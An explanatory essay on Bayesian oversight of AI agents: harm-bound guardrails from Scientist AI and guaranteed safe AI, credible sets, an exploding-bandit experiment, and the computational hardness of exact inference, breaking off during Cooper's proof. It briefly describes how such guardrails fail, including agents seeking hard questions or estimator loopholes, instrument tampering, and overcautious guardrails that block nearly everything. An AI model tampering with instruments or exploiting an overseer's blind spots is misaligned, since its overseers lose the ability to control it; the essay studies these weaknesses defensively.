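# What the intractability of probabilistic inference means for Bayesian oversight of AI

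## What a Bayesian overseer is asked to do

A Bayesian overseer is a guardrail, a program that checks, at run time, the actions another AI system proposes. It estimates the probability that each action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. The overseer is Bayesian because it bases this estimate on many candidate explanations of the world, assigning each a probability and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2023, hoping to obtain an upper bound on how dangerous a particular action can be, which testing alone does not provide. This bound is easy to define but, in general, very hard to compute.

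### Three theories about a water main

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water network and proposes to raise the pressure in an old main. Harm here means the main bursts. Nobody has dug up the pipe, so the overseer works with three theories, each a candidate model of how the world produces observations and harm. Under theory A the pipe is sound, under B corrosion has thinned it, and under C a joint has cracked.

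The overseer starts from a prior, the probability it gives each theory before looking at the data. The data are a month of pressure readings. Each theory makes those readings more or less probable, and the probability of the data on the supposition that a theory is true is that theory's likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

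Here τ is a theory, D is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over every theory τ′ under consideration. The result is the posterior, the probability of each theory given the data.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm under the theory | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.741 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
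| B: corroded | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.222 | 0.02 | 0.0044 |
| C: cracked | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.6 | 0.0222 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.54 | 1 | | 0.027 |

The bottom right-hand figure, about 0.027, is the posterior predictive probability of harm, which is the average of the theories' predictions weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Four fifths of it comes from theory C, which the data have nearly ruled out. In safety questions, the answer often depends on unlikely theories, which are also the ones a rough calculation is most likely to leave out.

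The three candidate answers in the table lead to different decisions. The single best theory gives 0.001, the average gives 0.027 and the most cautious theory gives 0.6. With a threshold of 0.01, an overseer that uses the single best theory lets the agent raise the pressure, but one that uses the average does not. With a threshold of 0.05, the averaging overseer also allows the action, and only one that uses the most cautious theory blocks it.

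If a second month of readings has the same likelihoods, the posteriors become 0.865, 0.130 and 0.005, and the average falls to about 0.007. Theory C still gives 0.6. Whether that figure should still count depends on the minimum posterior the designer sets for the credible set, the theories the guardrail must consult.

### Two families of proposal

Guaranteed safe AI is the broader of the two. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and may be one theory or a distribution over theories. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the rest of the vehicle, the surrounding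 space, the weather, and nearby people and objects. The specification is a ranked set of rules, and a backup system follows a smaller core of them when the car leaves the conditions the model covers.

They argue that the effort is worthwhile because red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

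The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this bound is only about 0.37. They answer the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model by saying that the model should include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. This seems right, but the difficulty then becomes computing the distribution over theories. The verifier can output a formal proof, but the definition also allows weaker results, such as an estimated bound on the probability of harm that converges as computing power grows. When the verifier outputs these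 weaker results, guaranteed safe AI is nearly the same project as Bayesian oversight.

The other family began with *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which took as its model a theorist who never runs experiments. One neural network would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A second network, trained by the first, would answer questions by approximating the posterior predictive. The theory-generating network has no goals and takes no actions, which is what "non-agentic" means in this literature. Bengio also suggested using the pair to police systems that do act, by estimating the probability that an action leads to major harm and rejecting the action if the estimate exceeds "a tiny but human-chosen threshold". The design is now called Scientist AI, and its most recent formal version appears in *Safety from Honesty in a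 Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

*The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, the organisation developing the design, illustrates the guardrail with a toy case. A user submits the statement that steps X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor, the network that assigns probabilities to statements, gives this one a probability of 55 per cent. Before releasing that figure, the system also estimates the probability that releasing it leads to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, and the probability of the same outcome if it releases nothing. The first of these is 30 per cent, which is far too high for a toxin, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction". The system therefore needs three probability estimates to handle one question, and two of them concern consequences in the wider world, where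 the relevant unknowns are hardest to list.

### Why a distribution and not a best guess

Bengio's original reason comes from the theory of causation. For almost any set of observations, several causal theories fit equally well but can predict different results when someone intervenes. Experiments would distinguish between them, but some experiments, such as moving the sun, are impossible. An action is an intervention, so the theories may well differ on the question the guardrail has to answer.

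Ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep several theories that fit the data. Bengio explains why in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post of February 2024. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to data, scores any one of the well-fitting theories as highly as a mixture of them. A network can therefore learn only one, and it may be confidently wrong on a new kind of question. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about learned world models and name Bayesian induction as the solution in theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on Scientist AI, extends the argument to the safety rules themselves. A rule in ordinary language has several plausible readings, and an overseer that keeps a posterior over them can reject an action that only some of them forbid.

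An overseer that keeps many theories must decide how to combine their predictions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions is like a vote with equal weights, and it works when the majority agrees with the correct member. If the correct member is in the minority, a dangerous action can be approved. Taking the committee's highest harm estimate avoids this, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper weights them by their posterior probabilities and proves bounds on the true probability of harm. The bounds hold under stated conditions, including realizability, the assumption that the true theory is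 among those considered and has positive prior probability.

Bengio's own posts also moved toward a stricter rule. The 2023 post applied the threshold to the average prediction across theories, while the 2024 post proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicted major harm. For almost any action, someone can devise a theory that fits the data and predicts disaster, so an overseer that heeded every such theory would permit almost nothing. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* therefore lists "moderate overcautiousness" as an open problem, along with estimating posteriors efficiently. The stricter rule still requires that estimate, because the posterior determines which theories count as plausible.

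Realizability, by contrast, is a reason to admit as many theories as possible. Bengio's 2024 post represents theories as computer programs of any length, which makes the set infinite, and gives a program of L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable. This prior favours simple theories but excludes none for being long, so it is at least reasonable to hope that the set contains a correct one.

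### Why nobody can list the theories

Even a finite set of theories can be too large to evaluate one by one. Suppose the overseer is uncertain about k yes-or-no questions, such as whether valve 17 sticks or whether sensor 4 reads high. Each combination of answers is a separate theory, so there are 2ᵏ theories. Ten questions give 1,024 theories, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Three hundred is a modest number of questions for a water network, and even more so for an economy. A machine that had evaluated a billion billion theories every second since the Big Bang would by now have finished only the case of 118 questions.

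The proponents acknowledge all this. In his first post, Bengio calls the exact calculations intractable, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact Bayesian induction is typically out of computational reach. Each new observation shrinks the set of plausible theories, in general exponentially fast. But Bengio concedes that the problem may remain intractable if the initial space of theories is infinite, and the overseer still has to find the theories that remain plausible.

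Making a prediction within a single theory can require a second sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet, given rain, may be easy to state. The probability of rain, given wet grass, requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including causes not stated in the question, such as a sprinkler. Statisticians call this summing over unstated variables marginalization. It can be infeasible even when the theory is known perfectly. The rules of Go, for example, fit on one page of code, but exact optimal play remains infeasible. The paper's remedy is amortized inference, which means training a neural network once, using a lot of computation, so that it can then return approximate answers quickly.

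A sum with a huge number of terms may be slow to compute, but it can be quick if it has structure that an algorithm can exploit. For example, if 300 valves fail independently, the probability that they all work is the product of 300 numbers, which a pocket calculator can handle. Computing the same probability by brute force would mean going through 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

### The vocabulary of computational complexity

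Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. It runs in exponential time if adding one to n multiplies its running time by a constant factor, as with 2ⁿ. At n = 300, n³ is 27 million, and a laptop can do that many steps in a moment. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Nearly every claim that a problem is intractable rests on an unproved assumption.

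That assumption concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution takes only polynomial time to check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula joins yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Checking one assignment is quick, but finding one that works may mean searching through 2ⁿ assignments for n variables. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution, and most researchers think the answer is no. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on 9 November that the question was still open, even after OpenAI's models had produced hundreds of new results in mathematics (*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026).

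A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem into another. For example, one can translate a sudoku of any size into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for satisfiability would then give a fast method for sudoku, so if sudoku has no fast method, neither does satisfiability. To show that inference is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into an inference problem, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP.

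Computing a probability generally requires counting solutions, not just finding one. If 300 unknowns are independent and each is as likely to be yes as no, the probability of harm is the number of harmful combinations divided by 2³⁰⁰. The class of such counting problems is called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and a problem is #P-hard if every problem in the class reduces to it. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because one exists exactly when the count is above zero, and it can be much harder. For example, a list might have several hundred lines, each describing a dangerous combination of faults, such as valve 3 stuck with the alarm off, or pump 2 down with valve 9 open. Finding one harmful case is trivial, because any case that fits the first line is harmful, but counting all the harmful cases is #P-hard, because the lines overlap in complicated ways.

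Some older papers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP. It says, roughly, that no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem with at most three variables per clause in subexponential time, that is, in time that grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, based on an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the running time of the version checked in the proof-checking language Lean as a polynomial factor times 2 raised to the power O(n(log log n)²/√log n). Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis need to be rechecked. Those that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected, because this running time still outgrows every polynomial.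 The algorithm is not a practical speed-up either. With logarithms to base two and the constant hidden in the O set to one, the exponent drops below n only when n exceeds 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, except in the very smallest problems.

NP-hardness and #P-hardness concern the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out an algorithm that is both fast and correct on every instance. Average-case analysis concerns performance over a specified distribution of instances, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on most instances that arise in practice. An overseer might therefore receive mostly easy questions, unless the agent it oversees has a reason to look for hard ones.

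An approximate answer might be enough, and its error can be additive or relative. An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the truth, which for the water main means between 0.017 and 0.037. An estimate with a relative error of a factor of two is between half and twice the truth, here between about 0.014 and 0.055. Either would be accurate enough for a threshold of 0.1. But suppose the harm is a catastrophe and the threshold is one in a million. An estimator that returned zero for every risk below one in a hundred would keep its additive error within 0.01 for those risks, yet the overseer would never block any of the actions that carried them. An estimate within a factor of two would still distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a thousand.

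## List what the harm bound has to compute

An overseer can allow an action if the action's harm bound is below the overseer's threshold. A harm bound is a number that is, with stated confidence, at least as large as the true probability of harm. The main theorems of this kind are in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). Their short proofs show which quantities the overseer has to calculate.

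In the paper, a theory is a probability distribution over everything the overseer might observe, and the true theory generates the data. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory gives its probability in any context, which includes the action under review. Developers do not have to write down a safety rule, but some process has to supply information about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work. In their simplest example, a theory gives the probability of each state of the world that could follow an action, and a separate function gives the probability that a state is harmful. The theory's harm probability is then a sum over all possible next states, which the overseer has to compute for every theory it consults.

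### Independent data

The easier case is data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose the theories are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), no two are the same distribution, and the true theory has a positive prior. Then the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1 as data accumulate. This property, called posterior consistency, follows here from a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949. The theorem guarantees consistency only on a set of theories with prior probability 1, as Miller notes in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018). This is enough for a countable list, because a theory with a positive prior cannot fall outside that set. In a continuum, each single theory can have prior probability zero, so the true one might fall outside it.

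Convergence can be slow. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two theories predict the data. Suppose a pressure sensor reads high half the time and a rival theory predicts 60 per cent. The divergence is about 0.02 per reading. If the rival started out 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable, the true theory needs about 680 readings to become equally probable.

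Proposition 3.3 turns consistency into a harm bound. For each theory, the overseer multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. It picks the theory with the largest product, which Bengio and colleagues call "cautious" but plausible, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. From some number N of observations onward, this bound is at least the true probability of harm. To see why, write p* and h* for the posterior and harm probability of the true theory, and p and h for those of the cautious one. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

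p* · h ≥ p · h ≥ p* · h*

The left inequality holds because p* is at least p, and the right one because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*.

For the water main, after one month of readings the largest product comes from theory C, the cracked joint, so the bound is 0.6. After three months with the same likelihoods, it comes from B, the corroded pipe, and the bound is 0.02. If the joint is cracked, that bound is thirty times too low. Three such months have a probability of one in a thousand under theory C. The theorem doesn't rule them out, because it guarantees only that some N exists, and no one can tell from the data whether N has passed.

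### Data that depend on the agent

An overseer's data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because the agent's actions affect what the overseer observes and the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. In the second half of their analysis, Bengio and colleagues therefore let a theory be a distribution over infinite sequences of observations, in which each observation may depend on all the earlier ones. The posterior then need not converge to the truth. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, the posterior stops changing after one step. But one can still prove that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall very far.

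Let i* be the index of the true theory and P(i*) its prior. The proof tracks W, the inverse of the true theory's posterior. W is large when the overseer has nearly ruled out the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation is never higher than its present value.

In the water main example, suppose theory C is true and has a prior of 0.2, so W starts at 5. Each month's readings are either normal or abnormal, and the probability of normal readings is 0.8 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.1 under C. Averaged over the theories, this probability is 0.54. If the readings are normal, C's posterior drops to 0.037 and W rises to 27. If they are abnormal, C's posterior rises to 0.391 and W falls to about 2.56. Under C, these outcomes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected value of W is 2.7 + 2.3 = 5, the same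 as its starting value.

This works for any set of theories. Bayes' rule multiplies W by the overseer's probability for the observation and divides it by the true theory's probability for the same observation. Taking the expectation weights each outcome by the true theory's probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the overseer's probabilities over the possible outcomes. That sum cannot exceed 1.

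The next step is Ville's inequality. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) explains that a non-negative supermartingale has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its initial value. If W were the price of a share and this bound were false, a trader could buy at the start, sell if the price ever reached 1/δ times the purchase price, and make money on average from a share whose expected price never rises.

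Applying this to W gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(i*). In the water main example with δ = 0.05, if the joint is cracked, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that theory C's posterior never falls below 0.01. The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so an overseer that checks a million actions does not have to divide δ by a million.

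No higher floor holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories in which the first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under its rival, and the theories agree from then on. If the first observation is 1 and P(i*) is small, the true theory's posterior drops to almost exactly δP(i*) and stays there.

### The weak bound and the credible set

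Proposition 4.3 follows almost at once. If the true theory's posterior is at least δP(i*), then dividing that posterior by δP(i*) gives at least 1. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the true theory's product of posterior and harm, divided by δP(i*). The overseer does not know which theory is true, so it uses the largest product among all of them:

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (posterior × harm) / δP(i*)

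Dividing by δP(i*) can make the bound too large to be useful. With δ = 0.05 and P(i*) = 2⁻²⁰, the overseer multiplies the largest product by about 21 million. For the bound to be below 1 per cent, every theory that predicts harm with certainty would need a posterior below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper concedes that the bound can be far above 1, in which case it doesn't constrain the probability of harm.

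The stronger bound avoids the division by using only a credible set of theories. The overseer ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and includes a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. When α is 1, the set normally contains only the top theory, and it grows as α shrinks.

Suppose α is smaller than δP(i*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above α at all times (Proposition 4.2). The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with a posterior above α always qualifies for the credible set. The true theory is therefore in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5).

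The table applies all three bounds to the water main, with the same likelihoods every month, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.009. Because the overseer does not know which theory is true, the table uses the smallest prior, 0.2, for P(i*), which makes δP(i*) 0.01.

| Months of readings | Posterior of A, B, C | Proposition 3.3 | Weak bound (4.3) | Strong bound (4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741, 0.222, 0.037 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
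| 2 | 0.865, 0.130, 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.930, 0.070, 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.964, 0.036, 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The strong bound drops to 0.02 in the second month, when theory C leaves the credible set, and stays there until theory B leaves in the seventh. If the joint is cracked, the bound is wrong from the second month on. This is one of the failures that δ allows for, because two normal months in a row have a probability of only 1 per cent under theory C.

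The strong bound also holds for every possible action at once. It can fail only if the true theory has left the set, and the agent's next proposed action does not affect whether it has. An agent therefore gains nothing by searching for an action on which the bound fails, provided that the overseer has computed the set and the maximum exactly.

### Earlier pessimistic agents

Most of this machinery comes from earlier work by Michael Cohen, one of the paper's lead authors, on agents designed to be cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models. If that worst case is as bad as possible, or if a mentor seems likely to do much better,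 the agent hands the decision to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof uses the same supermartingale and a hypothetical model. For any event that has never happened, this model is a copy of the true model, except that the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then the two models predict the same data, so the copy's posterior stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the copy is probably always among the models it consults, so the agent either avoids causing the event or defers to the mentor. The designers never have to describe the event, but the agent's models must be able to detect it within their computing limits. Cohen and Hutter write that "The price of this is intractability".

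The α rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), and Proposition 4.4 is a variant of one of that paper's theorems. The paper's agent imitates a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the credible set gives to the demonstrator choosing that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator for help. In a toy simulation with about half a million models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help on about 487 of 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. The simulated clients quit if they get badly chosen restaurant recommendations, and none quit in any run.

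The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm, whereas the imitator uses the lowest probability of an action. When the imitator is unsure, it makes a query, and the answer helps it decide between the models that disagree. Blocking an action provides no evidence about what the action would have done, so the guardrail may never become less cautious.

Keeping improbable theories has a benefit that averaging lacks, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with tampering. Suppose that one theory correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the instruments record harm. While the instruments work, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected. If someone then tampers with the instruments, the new records favour the wrong theory. But a credible set with a small enough α very probably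 contains both theories until the first tampering. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### What the guarantee assumes

The set of theories must be countable, which is a mild requirement because the set of all computer programs is countable. Realizability, the assumption that the true theory is one of the theories considered, is harder to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues call it infeasible in many real contexts, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. If the true theory is missing, the posterior may keep shifting between wrong theories forever.

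The condition that α be smaller than δP(i*) poses a different problem, because P(i*) is the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true. If α is too large, the guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in the overseer's output reveals this. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating P(i*).

Bengio's 2⁻ᴸ prior for programs of L bits gives long theories tiny weights. Any useful theory of a water network would need more than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text. If the weight is exactly 2⁻ᴸ and the true theory needs a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, α must be below roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁴¹⁰ for 95 per cent confidence. A credible set with that α would contain a great many implausible theories.

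Both papers on cautious agents suggest a partial remedy. The demonstrator or mentor makes the first N decisions, and the overseer then treats the resulting posterior as its new prior. If about half of the models, by weight, confidently mispredict each step, the true model's weight nearly doubles every time, and a hundred such steps could raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a reasonably large value. If the rivals drop out one at a time, the weight barely rises. The designer would still have to guess how far it had risen, and someone trustworthy would have to make the decisions in the meantime.

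### How large the credible set can get

Even if the list of theories is infinite, the credible set is finite for any α above zero. A short argument in the paper by Bengio and colleagues gives its maximum size. Go down the ranking and keep a running total of the posteriors. A theory qualifies only if it makes up at least a fraction α of the total that includes it, so each new member multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at p₁, the posterior of the top theory, and cannot exceed 1. If the set has N members, then

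N ≤ 1 + ln(1/p₁) / (−ln(1 − α)) ≈ 1 + ln(1/p₁)/α

where the approximation holds for small α. Suppose that δ is 0.05, that the top theory has half the posterior, and that α is as large as the guarantee allows. If the true theory's prior is 2⁻²⁰, the credible set has at most about 14.5 million members. If the prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the maximum is about 1.8 × 10³¹.

These figures can come down slightly, because every member's posterior is at least as large as the last member's, which is at least α times the total. N is therefore at most 1 + (1 − p₁)/α, or about 10.5 million and 1.3 × 10³¹ in the same two cases. A set reaches this size only if one theory has half the posterior and the other members share the remaining half equally.

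Real posteriors may be much more uneven, so these numbers are ceilings, not expected sizes. If the top theory had 99 per cent of the posterior, the ceiling in the 2⁻²⁰ case would be about 210,000. But the theorem does not rule out a set near the ceiling, and a machine that checked a billion billion theories a second would need about 400,000 years to go through 1.3 × 10³¹ of them. The ceiling also counts only the theories in the set, and the overseer has to find these among all the others.

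### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small artificial bandit problem. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts, and this one has ten. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. Actual rewards are normally distributed around that average with a variance of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them.

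If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps. A guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold, and if it removes them all, the episode ends.

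The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. The first uses the rule from Proposition 3.3, although the data here are not independent and different lists can amount to the same theory. The second uses the credible set from Proposition 4.5. The third averages over the posterior. The fourth, unlike the others, is given the true theory and serves as a standard of comparison.

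At small thresholds, the agent almost never died with the cheating guardrail and never died with the averaging one. At a threshold of 0.1, it died often even with the cheating guardrail. The threshold limits only the risk of each action, not the total risk, so an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, dies in about 93 per cent of episodes. The agent also died often with the averaging guardrail at the larger thresholds, and it generally earned less than with the cheating one.

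The credible-set guardrail's results depended almost entirely on α. With α close to 1, it used few theories and rarely blocked an action, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 0.1 threshold early deaths eventually cancelled the gain. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as conservative as the credible-set guardrail at low α.

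The guarantee applies only at conservative values of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. At that setting the credible set contains all 1,024 theories before the first reward arrives. Under one of them, every feature adds to the reward and each arm has its highest possible probability of exploding. If that makes the guardrail reject all ten arms, the episode ends before the agent has collected any evidence against the theory. The values of α that let the agent earn a reasonable reward may well be useful, but the theorem does not justify trusting them.

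A separate test measured how often the credible-set estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths. For larger α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theory guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall results came from the less dangerous arms, so anyone testing a guardrail should report its errors on dangerous actions separately.

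All the inference in these experiments was exact. Bengio describes them as toy settings where "the Bayesian calculations can be made exactly". With 1,024 theories, a program can quickly update every posterior and sort the list, and the probability of an explosion under each theory is the area of one tail of a normal distribution. The true theory is always on the list. The experiments show how the decision rules behave with exact Bayesian calculations, but not whether anyone could do those calculations for a larger problem, or how the rules behave with approximate ones. In a forum post, a member of Bengio's team expected readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed.

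### The calculations that remain

The paper ends with six open problems. One is overcaution, for which Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Another is turning a safety rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The other four are at least partly about computation: estimating the posterior, finding a cautious theory quickly enough to use at run time, working with partial theories because a complete one would be too large, and correcting for the errors of a learned estimator, including any loopholes the agent has found in it. Bengio and colleagues hope to use amortized inference for the first two of these four.

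An overseer that uses the strong bound must compute four things. The table compares the work in the bandit with the work when a theory consists of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions.

| Quantity | In the bandit | With 300 yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of each theory | 1,024 products and their sum | A sum with 2³⁰⁰ terms, unless the problem has structure to exploit |
| Probability of harm under a theory | One tail of a normal distribution | A sum over everything the theory leaves open |
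| Membership of the credible set | Sorting 1,024 numbers | Ranking the theories, or adding up the posteriors of all those above a candidate |
| Most cautious theory in the set | The largest of at most 1,024 numbers for each arm | A search over the set, repeated for every proposed action |

The weak bound needs the enormous sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, but some other rules do not. Proposition 3.3 needs only the theory with the largest product, and dividing every product by the same sum does not change which is largest. The sum also cancels from the test for membership of the credible set, because that test compares a theory only with those ranked above it. An overseer that could list theories in order of posterior would never need the sum for this test, but it would have to find the most probable theories first, and then millions more in the right order.

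According to Bengio and colleagues, approximating the credible set is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". One reason is that the theories that matter can be very improbable. If a network draws theories in exact proportion to their posteriors, its average predictions may be excellent after a few thousand draws. But with δ = 0.05 and a prior of 2⁻²⁰, a theory at the edge of the guaranteed range has a posterior of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so it turns up on average once in 21 million draws. If it is the only theory that predicts a disaster, the overseer's bound will be too low until the network draws it.

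The search for the most cautious theory has a similar weakness, since failing to find a theory that predicts harm is reassuring only if the search was thorough. In February 2024 Bengio proposed that a network might instead prove mathematically that no plausible theory predicts harm above the threshold. Such a proof would remove the doubt about the search, but the network would still have to find one for each new action.

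## Check whether exact inference is feasible

An overseer with 300 yes-or-no questions cannot add up 2³⁰⁰ terms one by one, so it needs a shortcut. A Bayesian network, which compactly represents a probability distribution over many variables, is the obvious place to look for one. Most theorems about the difficulty of inference concern these networks. The theorems also apply to any richer class of theories that includes them, such as computer programs.

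### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing directly to it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

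Tacettin's (2002) master's thesis, *A Polynomial Transformation from Vertex Cover Problem to Exact Inference Problem*, gives probabilities for the wet-grass example, which has four yes-or-no variables. Cloud cover affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, and the sprinkler and rain affect whether the grass is wet. Suppose it is raining and the grass is wet. The sky may or may not be cloudy, so there are two cases in which the sprinkler is running, and their probabilities add up to 0.0891. The probabilities of the two cases in which it is off add up to 0.3690. The probability that the sprinkler is running is therefore 0.0891/(0.0891 + 0.3690), or about 0.19. Calculating a probability this way, without approximation, is called exact inference.

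A Bayesian network's probability tables can be much shorter than a list of the probabilities of every combination of values. With 300 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, the tables need at most 2,400 numbers, whereas the full list would need 2³⁰⁰ − 1. Complexity results measure the size of an inference problem by the size of the tables, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, so a polynomial-time algorithm's running time must grow at most polynomially with the size of the tables.

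### Cooper's proof

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof translates satisfiability into inference. It starts from a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and asks whether all the clauses can hold at once. Take these three clauses:

(a or b or c), (not a or not b or c), (a or not b or not c)

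Tacettin sets out the construction in three steps:

1. Each variable becomes a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are its three variables. Its table contains only ones and zeros, so the node is true exactly when the clause holds.
3. A final node is true exactly when every clause node is true.

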